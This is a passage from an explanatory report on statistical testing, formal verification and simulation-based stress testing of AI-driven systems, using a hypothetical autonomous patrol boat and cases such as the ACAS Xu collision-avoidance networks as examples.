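Developers often score many models on the same data and keep the best, whose score is then partly luck. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's true error rate can exceed its measured one. If developers choose among M models after scoring each on the same n independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model's true error rate is at most

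measured error rate + √[ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Suppose the patrol boat's developers train 50 versions of the model, score them all on 10,000 craft, and choose the one that misses the fewest, at 1%. With δ at 0.05, the second term is √[(3.91 + 3.00) / 20,000], or 1.9 percentage points. The developers can claim with 95% confidence that the chosen model misses at most 2.9%, which meets the limit. The second term would have been 1.2 points if they had trained only one version.

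In principle, the same theorem covers training, because training selects one setting of the network's parameters from all possible settings. Developers could then derive a guarantee from the training data without a separate test set. But a network with 100 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 3.2 billion possible settings. Even with a million independent training images, the second term is about 33, or 3,300%. Since a miss rate can't exceed 100%, this limit is uninformative. Mathematicians have tightened such bounds, for example by compressing the network so that fewer bits describe it, but for large networks a separate test set still usually gives a much lower limit.

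Every bound of this kind assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the same mix of cases the model will handle in service, and it limits only the average error rate.

### Conformal prediction

The methods above measure a model as it is, while conformal prediction adjusts the model's output to meet a chosen error rate. In its usual form, the software gives a set of possible answers, such as "canoe or log", or a range of distances. The set or range has a guaranteed probability, called coverage, of containing the right answer, say 97%.

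The patrol boat's developers could apply the idea to the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. The model gives each craft a score. The developers record the scores of 999 craft that they did not use for training, each from a different encounter, and set the threshold at the 30th lowest score. In service, the model misses any craft that scores below the threshold.

If the next craft comes from the same mix as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The model misses the craft only if its score falls in the lowest 30 places, a probability of 30 in 1,000, or 3%. This holds however the model works and however good it is, but a poor model will raise more false alarms. If it gives very low scores to 5% of craft, the threshold has to be so low that the alarm may sound almost constantly.

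The 3% miss rate is an average in two ways. First, it averages over the groups of 999 craft that the developers might have collected. Any one group gives a threshold that is a little too high or too low, and nearly half the time the miss rate is above 3%. Developers who want 95% confidence that their own threshold's miss rate is at most 3% can use the 21st lowest score instead.

The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate across all craft, because the ranking argument doesn't depend on misses being spread evenly. If 90% of craft are easy to see, a threshold that misses 1% of those and 21% of the rest exactly meets a guarantee of 3% overall.

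Developers can set a separate threshold for each slice they can recognize in service, such as night. Setting it at the lowest score among 33 craft from a slice keeps the expected miss rate for that slice just under 3%. But a sample of 33 has a 37% chance of giving a threshold that misses more than 3%. To cut that chance to 5%, developers need 99 craft from the slice, the same number as in the failure-free test and for the same reason.

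If the mix of traffic shifts, the next craft is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the guarantee no longer holds. In a foggy month when 60% of craft are hard to see, the same threshold misses 13%. Developers who know the new mix can reweight the scores to restore the guarantee. Other versions of the method continually adjust the threshold as errors are discovered. This works well for forecasting electricity demand, where the true figure arrives the next day, but a patrol boat's operators seldom find out about the craft it missed.

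### Counting earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine a prior belief about the failure rate with the results of trials. But the calculation requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one in detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor commits to a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the model misses at most 1% of craft". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion. After n trials without a miss, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1%, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the 3% limit, since a model there is the unacceptable one most likely to survive the trials. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence,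 the probability that the model meets the limit is then at least

θ × 0.99ⁿ / (θ × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.97ⁿ)

With θ at 90%, 37 trials without a miss raise the probability that the model is good to 95%. With θ at 50%, it takes 145 such trials, more than the 99 the ordinary test requires. The ordinary test limits how often a bad model would pass, whereas the Bayesian test gives a probability that the model being tested is good, which depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

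The reduction in testing is justified only if the initial statement is sound. That statement has to rest on other evidence, such as trials of a previous version, and assessors must not use the same evidence twice. For a retrained network, the previous version's results are weaker support than they seem, since D'Amour and colleagues found that copies differing only in random seed behaved quite differently in unfamiliar conditions. The method also keeps the usual assumptions that trials are independent and representative, and that the failure rate stays constant. Even with this method, aviation's target of less than one failure in a billion hours remains impractical to verify by testing. An assessor who was already 90% sure that a system failed less than once in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it met the target.

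Reliability growth curves use a different kind of earlier evidence, the record of improvement during development. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test again. They plot the failure rate after each fix, fit a curve, and extend it to predict the rate after the latest fix. If the prediction is sound, they don't need to test the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix removes about three-quarters of the remaining failures. At that rate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Even this may be too optimistic, because progress slowed after the first few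 bugs, leaving the measured failure rate for the sixth fix three times as high as the curve predicts.

The method assumes that each fix removes a fault without adding one, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that the trend continues. These assumptions can be reasonable for the boat's route planner if it is ordinary code and the target is modest. They are less reasonable for the boat's perception model, because retraining changes parameters throughout the network. A version that has learned to recognize kayaks may have become worse at recognizing sailing dinghies. A growth curve can still help managers decide whether more development is worthwhile, but a guarantee for the final model requires new trials.

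### DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified program

Generative models, which produce text or images, are harder to sample than harbor traffic because users can phrase the same request in countless ways. The program page for DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) compares current evaluations to quizzes for people and warns that simply rewording a question might change a model's answer. The program aims to develop mathematics that predicts how a model will perform on material it has not been tested on.

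The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work into three levels of capability:

- Specific problems: researchers use results on some problems to predict results on others like them. Predictions should be within 5% of the value that a test then gives.
- Classes of problems: researchers predict performance across a whole kind of task, such as logical reasoning, and on tasks that combine several skills.
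- Natural classes: researchers work backward from a class of problems to the model design that suits it best, if possible before anyone trains the model.

Some teams develop the theories, and separate teams test them on openly available models. The call requires tests on Llama, a language model, and on at least one other model from a list that includes image generators and ViT, a vision network. ViT is the closest to the patrol boat's perception model, but the program isn't designed for detectors on vehicles.

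A 5% margin would also be too wide for the boat. If a theory predicted recall of 97% and the true figure were 5% lower, the model would miss about 8% of craft instead of 3%. Such a prediction could help a buyer compare models or decide where to test, but it could not replace the 99 trials. The call suggests checking predictions by repeatedly holding back some of the problems, but these come from the same source as the others. Predictions for unfamiliar sources are more useful and harder to get right.

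*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for predicting language models' scores. Its users train an "assessor", a second model that predicts whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. They develop the assessor on part of a set of 11,383 questions, then test it on the rest of that set and on 5,761 questions from a different set. An assessor that worked on both sets could be used to identify questions to refer to a person.

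DARPA planned two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists a contract awarded to the research company SRI International on May 15, 2025. If the first phase began then, it did not end until November 2026.

Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million evaluation contract, is building a toolkit called MAGNET to test the theories. According to its article *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), MAGNET will compare the theorists' predictions with the behavior of current, full-scale models, including on deliberately difficult and unfamiliar problems. The project's first paper, for a workshop in December 2025, proposed "evaluation cards" that record each test's conditions, limits and claims, so that developers and evaluators agree beforehand on what a result would establish. Kitware's article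 does not report any prediction that has met the 5% target yet.

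## What mathematical proof can guarantee about a neural network

A statistical test limits how often a network fails on average, over the mix of cases that testers sampled. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, however rare, so it still holds if the mix changes or an opponent chooses the conditions. Engineers write the verification problem as

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

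where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and S is the set of safe outputs. X normally contains far too many inputs to run one by one, so a program has to reason about all of them together. It may find a proof, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside S. It may also run out of time and settle nothing.

### Bounding and splitting

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A tiny example is

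y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

with x anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose the output is safe if y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value each part of the network can take. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5. The true range of y is 0 to 1, because x and −x can't both be positive, but the method doesn't account for this because it bounds each term separately.

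Splitting on the sign of x recovers the upper bound of 1 on y. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When a program adds these two bounds, the x terms cancel, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.

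The leading programs combine these steps in a method called branch and bound. They usually search for a counterexample first. If they find none, they compute bounds like the straight lines above for every layer. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem, either by dividing the input range or by treating the positive and negative cases of one ReLU separately. They then compute new bounds for each part and continue until they have proved every part safe or found a counterexample.

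A ReLU needs no split if its input has the same sign throughout the set. Each of the others can double the number of cases, so 20 can produce about a million cases and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Typical cases are much easier, and the Reluplex program often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest. A larger input set leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the computing time depends on the size of the set as well as the size of the network.

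### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tested these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

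The system chooses among the networks according to its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

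Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad output between the tested points. Katz and colleagues used their program, Reluplex, to check ten properties. One was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked in just under eight hours. It took more than five hours to prove another property, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

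Some properties turned out to be false. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the original table, so the developers planned to retrain the network. A different property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behavior was acceptable and the property too strict. Five checks ran out of time before producing a result.

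Three programs each settled all 186 of these combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They proved the property for 139 combinations and found counterexamples for the other 47.

All these properties concern a single output from a network. A flight's safety depends on a long series of outputs, one per second, and on how the aircraft moves between them. Even if a network correctly advises a turn every time, the advice could come too late.

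Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. To make the task easy for the system, they assumed that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every instruction exactly and at once. They divided all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program worked backward one second at a time to check whether the flight could have begun with the aircraft safely apart. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks.

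The program usually found an unsafe flight in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such flights without the rounding, and the aircraft still nearly collided. In one case, a fast intruder was coming up from behind and the slower aircraft was already moving out of its way. The system turned the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, causing a near-collision.

Random simulation rarely finds near-collisions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters included about 17 on average. When the vertical separation was changing, most batches of 1.5 million included none.

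Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the top of its speed range. That proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so engineers could rely on it only if they flew that version. They found another near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

### Proofs about a network and its vehicle together

Other programs use reachability analysis, which works forward from the starting conditions. At each step, they compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could have reached and check that the set contains no unsafe state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four programs that applied this method to 12 standard problems with small networks as controllers. One of them, CORA, took about three seconds to prove that a network-controlled car keeps a safe distance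 for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down.

A related problem uses nine networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend. If the pilot always chose the middle of the accelerations the advice allowed, CORA proved that aircraft initially descending at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second would stay safe for the next ten seconds. It found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always made the worst permitted choice, only the slowest descent, at 19.5 feet per second, was safe. A guarantee for the patrol boat's steering would likewise depend on how closely the boat follows its commands.

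The computed set must include every reachable state, so it is usually somewhat larger than the true set, and the excess can grow with each step. Simulated flights of a spacecraft approaching another to dock looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to prove anything about the 40-second maneuver. Developers can make proofs easier by training a controller on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a small robot that steers around an obstacle, but only about two seconds for one trained this way. Small controllers with a few meaningful inputs are well suited to proof, which makes them attractive as backups for more complex ones.

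### How large a network the solvers can handle

In the 2026 competition, 13 programs ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results varied a great deal between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
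| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an older photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner settled every question about VGG16, even though that network is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers. Some of those questions allowed changes to only one pixel, which probably left few ReLUs undecided. Transformers use functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound tightly. The winner's developers proposed the questions about the transformers and the 100-object classifiers, and they left out the easiest ones. The results therefore don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

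The second-placed program, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Verification programs can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. A program that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The scoring can't confirm that those proofs are correct, because it penalizes a false proof only if a counterexample is known, and the winner's developers had left out the images for which they could find one. The competition's organizers want every program to eventually output a proof that separate software can check.

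Most of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. For an input very close to the limit, the network on the boat might give a different answer from the one in the proof.

### Why perception resists proof

The set X for an ACAS Xu network is easy to write down, because "the intruder is directly ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of angles, distances and speeds. To prove that the patrol boat's model detects small craft, engineers would have to define the set of all images that contain small craft. An image is a list of millions of brightness values. Nobody knows a formula that separates the lists that show a canoe from those that show a log, and if engineers had one, they could use it as the detector.

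In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call a version of this problem the embedding gap. People state requirements in terms of objects in the world, such as canoes, but verification programs need statements about the network's numerical inputs.

The usual way around this is to start with a real image that people have labeled and prove that small changes don't affect the answer. If x₀ is the image and ε is the largest change allowed in any brightness value, the property is

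f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

In the competition's transformer questions, ε was one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A proof for that ε covers an enormous number of images and shows that tampering within the limit can't change the model's answer. But two photographs of the same canoe taken a second apart differ by far more than one step in many pixels, so a proof about one doesn't cover the other. The proof also depends on the label, so if labelers marked a kayak as background, it could show that the model reliably ignores that kayak.

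The competition network most similar to the patrol boat's model was a simplified object detector. In 66 of 72 cases, the winner proved that small changes to the image would not hide the object. However, the images measured only 52 by 52 pixels, and a high-definition frame from the boat's camera has more than 700 times as many pixels.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network correctly labeled 84% of a standard set of small photographs, and was provably correct on 66% when each pixel value could change by up to two steps. For changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design was correct on 57% and provably correct on 35%. Losses on that scale are too large for a boat that may miss only 3% of craft.

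Testers can still combine proof with sampling. Suppose they photograph 99 independently chosen craft, and a program proves for each photograph that the model would detect the craft despite any change of one step. The testers can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 3% of craft would escape detection if an opponent made changes of that size. This claim about craft in general still depends on the sample, because the proofs cover only small changes to the 99 photographs.

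Researchers have also tried to describe how a camera produces its images. For one set of questions in the competition, they used detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how much each pixel could change as a camera moved. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. But the camera movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimeter. The calculation also lets each pixel vary separately, so some of the counterexamples may be images that no camera could take.

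Another approach uses a second network to draw the images. In the competition's version, it takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verification program treats this network and the one that estimates the distance as a single network with five inputs, which are much easier to cover than thousands of pixels. The winner proved eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

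For the patrol boat, the inputs could be the distance to a canoe, the height of the waves and the density of the fog. A proof would then cover every combination within the chosen ranges, including those testers never tried. But it would apply only to images the second network can generate. If the network's fog doesn't look like real fog, the proof guarantees little about performance in the harbor, so engineers have to validate the images as they would any other synthetic data.

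### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general framework with three components for proving properties of AI systems. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it may be a limit on a probability instead of a certainty.

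Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu fits this pattern on a small scale. Its world model was the equations of flight, its specification was the 500-foot separation, and its verifier was the backward search. For the patrol boat, the world model would have to cover how the boat responds to its rudder, how other vessels may move and how the cameras can fail.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for most important uses. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a program could reason with, and engineers rarely know the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, argues that proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software tools but doesn't consider them a substitute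 for other work on AI safety. Computer chips give another reason for caution, since chipmakers prove that individual circuits, such as those for division, are correct but still rely on simulation to check whole chips.

The proposal already includes a partial answer to the objection about completeness. The world model needs to cover only effects that matter to the specification, and engineers can make pessimistic assumptions about anything uncertain. For example, they don't need to predict what a ferry's captain will do if they can prove that their own boat is safe whatever the ferry is physically able to do.

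Overly pessimistic assumptions, however, can make the desired property false. Bak and Tran note that no collision-avoidance system can be safe against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. Likewise, a patrol boat cannot be guaranteed to avoid a faster speedboat that is trying to ram it. The navy could instead try to prove that the boat avoids vessels that hold their course, which would be useful around ferries but much less useful around smugglers.

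Supporters also reply that the past rarity of formal proof is a poor guide to its future, because AI can now do much of the work. That work could include building the world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model of their surroundings together with a simplified symbolic version that a program can analyze. The agent would measure the difference between the two and correct the model as it gained experience. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) instead represents the world model as a readable program. If the program exactly follows the declared rules, planning with it adds no error, and any remaining errors come from the specification or perception.

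The framework is therefore most convincing for systems such as a docking spacecraft, where engineers already have good equations and can measure the inputs directly, and least convincing where the danger depends on people, living things or the content of an image.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write ordinary software and prove it correct. Emergence AI's *VCG* turns a plain-English request into a Python program and produces a machine-checked certificate for each component it verifies. It solved 94.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The closest earlier system solved 77%, but the two used different language models. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes extensions that let coding agents choose and run more than 60 verification programs without a specialist to set them up.

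This could make proofs practical for much of the patrol boat's conventional code, such as its route planner. Its developers would still have to decide what to prove. *New open tool*, a newsletter about verified programming with AI, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted it to guarantee. The newsletter's writers built claimcheck to help find such differences. A language model translates the proved statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the tool then compares the translation with the requirement and flags disagreements.

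Suppose the boat must sound its horn when a craft comes within 200 meters. An AI agent could write the code and prove that the horn sounds whenever the recorded distance to a craft falls below 200 meters. Claimcheck might flag the error if the agent had used 200 feet instead. But if the perception model misses a canoe, the software records no distance and the horn stays silent, even though the proof is correct. To extend the proof to the perception model, somebody would have to define mathematically when an image shows a canoe, and better proof-writing doesn't supply that definition.

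## How simulation and test design search for failures

No proof yet covers how the patrol boat will respond to a canoe in a real harbor, so testers still have to run the boat and see what happens. To support a claim about the miss rate, they need random encounters with harbor traffic, but these are a slow way to find out what makes the boat fail. Testers can find failures much sooner by choosing their trials, on the water or in a simulator.

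### Covering every pair of conditions

The boat's eight three-level factors form 252 pairs of levels, such as "night" with "canoe", and each trial includes 28 of them. Nine trials would be enough if no pair repeated, but with eight factors, some pairs must repeat before all are covered. A list of trials that includes every pair at least once is called a covering array. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 13 as the smallest possible number of trials for eight three-level factors.

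Testers can arrange the 13 trials so that only two have the impossible combination of night and sun glare, then replace each of those with two versions, one at night without glare and one in daytime with glare. The resulting 15 trials include every possible pair of settings. At half an hour each, they take seven and a half hours plus the wait for fog, compared with 137 days for all 6,561 combinations.

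The reduction in trials grows with the number of factors. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a construction that handles up to 40 three-level factors in 81 trials. Testing every combination of 20 such factors would take 3.5 billion trials.

Covering arrays are good at finding faults that appear whenever two particular conditions occur together. If the boat's software crashes whenever it tracks a dinghy in rain, at least one of the 15 trials will reveal it. A fault that needs three conditions may go undetected. Fifteen trials contain at most 840 of the 1,476 possible three-way combinations, so at least 43% go untested, perhaps including a canoe at night in fog. Any set of trials covers some share of these combinations, even if testers ran it for another purpose, and NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* deals with measuring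 that share.

A single trial also reveals little about a failure that happens only some of the time. If the model misses 20% of canoes at night and only one trial includes a canoe at night, the model has an 80% chance of passing that trial.

To find out how much each condition matters, testers need a designed experiment that varies several factors together in a balanced pattern. One such pattern is an orthogonal array, in which, for any two factors, every pair of levels appears equally often. Testers have to leave out glare, because balance would require glare at night, but the other seven factors fit into 18 trials. Six trials have calm seas, six moderate and six rough, and each group has the same mix of levels for every other factor. Testers can therefore compare the average distance at which the model first reports a craft in each group, and attribute most of the difference to the sea.

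This comparison works well if the effects of the conditions roughly add up. If rain and rough seas each do little harm alone but blind the camera together, the averages would show a modest effect for each, and testers might never suspect the combination. This risk is greater with a brittle learned model than with a hull or an engine.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

In a simulator nobody has to wait for fog, and software can choose each run in light of the previous ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a way to do this. The simulator contains the system and everything random around it, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other craft. The software looks for the most probable sequence of these disturbances that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem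 as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where each s is a state of the simulator, each a is a choice of disturbance, and E is the set of failures, for example collisions.

The search has to account for probability because some failure is almost always possible. A speedboat can swerve into the patrol boat at the last second, and finding that out doesn't help the designers much.

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn less. A run that ends in a failure earns a large bonus, while any other run receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the craft missed each other, which guides the search toward collisions before it has found any. The software needs to control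 only the simulator's random numbers, so a navy could use it on a boat whose code the contractor won't share.

Researchers searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. An encounter counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one three-aircraft failure, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three got the same instruction and never separated. The developers knew of this problem and were working on it.

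The software chose the pilots' maneuvers to cause failures, so the 18 failures don't mean that 18% of encounters end badly. The search may also have missed a failure in the other 82 encounters, so those can't be counted as safe.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. Each search used 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in encounters found from 10 of them, and TCAS alone in encounters found from 22. This fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. However, ACAS X warns pilots later to avoid needless alerts, and the searches showed that this is sometimes a disadvantage when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. After retraining their model, the patrol boat's developers could use the same method to look for craft that the old model detected and the new one misses.

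Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the basic method tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same type. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, they found a wider range of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) also trains a simulated driver to cause collisions but favors plausible behavior. For the patrol boat, engineers could reduce the reward when the other craft breaks the rules of navigation.

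Most early demonstrations used simplified driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a second search method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods varied the error in the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position, and both found failures where random simulation found none. Principal component analysis then identified error patterns common to the failures. Developers can use such patterns to decide what to fix. For instance, if most of the patrol boat's simulated collisions followed an overestimate of distance, they would start by fixing how the boat estimates distance.

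### Making rare failures common

A search shows how a system can fail but not how often it will. The simplest way to estimate that is to run N random encounters and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure rate is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is about

1 / √(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule. At one failure per million runs, that takes 100 million runs, which would take a single computer more than three years at one run per second. To be 95% confident of an error below 10%, testers would need about 384 million runs.

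Importance sampling makes failures frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the real probability of encounter x, and q(x) the probability with which testers generate it in the simulator. With f(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose the patrol boat hits a ferry only if the ferry turns suddenly while glare blinds the camera. Each condition occurs independently in one encounter in 1,000, so the collision rate is one in a million. Testers set the simulator to produce each condition in half of all runs, and a quarter of the runs then end in a collision. To correct for the added collisions, each one counts as (0.001 / 0.5)², or four millionths, of a failure. If 75 of 300 runs end in a collision, the estimated rate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. The estimate's typical error is 10%, and matching that with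 ordinary runs would take 100 million of them.

The method works so well in this example because the testers already knew what causes the collisions. Suppose the boat has a second fault, which causes a collision in one encounter in a million, without a sudden turn or glare. The true rate is then two in a million. The 300 runs would include this fault in only about one in 13,000 experiments, so testers would almost always report a rate of one in a million, still with an apparent error of 10%. The method gives the right answer on average over many experiments, but a navy will normally run only one experiment.

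Formal limits on the error can expose the problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops limits that hold for a finite number of runs, and discusses Hoeffding's inequality, an older limit that requires knowing only the largest possible weight. In the ferry example, an ordinary run has a weight of about 4, so with 300 runs Hoeffding's inequality can establish only that the true collision rate is below about 28%, at 95% confidence. The much smaller error of 10% depends on the testers having found every important way to fail.

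Software can help choose q. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate, a cheap approximation of the simulator, to predict where failures lie. Subset simulation instead approaches the failure in stages. Testers find the tenth of runs that come closest to a collision, generate variations on those, keep the closest tenth again, and continue. Six stages reach a probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability with an error of 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total if the runs were independent, and more in practice because the variations resemble one another. Industry testers who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for automated driving, said they already use similar techniques. They said a key limitation is that realistic scenarios have too many variables.

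### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the difficulty on roads, where dangerous events are rare and scattered among a huge number of possible situations. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) had reported a large speed-up in testing using importance sampling.

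In one simulator, the surrounding vehicles mostly drive the way vehicles do in real traffic data. At selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Over 99% of moments in ordinary traffic involve no danger, so the researchers removed these from the network's training and linked the dangerous moments directly to one another. A comparable network trained without this step failed to learn to cause crashes.

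The vehicle under test crashed about once in six million ordinary runs on 400 meters of two-lane highway. Estimating that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took 190 million ordinary runs but only 91,000 accelerated ones, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated runs, so the speed-up might have been larger if the crashes had not had such unequal weights. A few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an estimate.

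The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. But so few tests would probably miss any type of crash that the network had not learned to provoke. The study mainly varied the traffic and the road layout, and left out weather. Since the other vehicles were virtual, the track tests provide little evidence about whether the car's cameras would detect real ones.

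The Michigan group has since moved from measuring safety to improving it. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. In simulation, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, and the vehicle can learn from them how to avoid a collision. Henry Liu, who leads the group, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training to correct one fault makes another appear.

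Developers who train a vehicle in a simulator shouldn't rely on that simulator alone to measure the improvement. The vehicle may have learned to avoid the particular kinds of bad driving that the simulator produces, so developers also need to test it in different scenarios or real trials.

### Checking the simulator against reality

To validate a simulator of the harbor, testers would record real encounters, including the waves, the light and the position of every craft. They would reproduce each encounter in the simulator and compare the results. If they adjust the simulator to match, they need new encounters to check it, just as developers need a fresh test set after adjusting a model.

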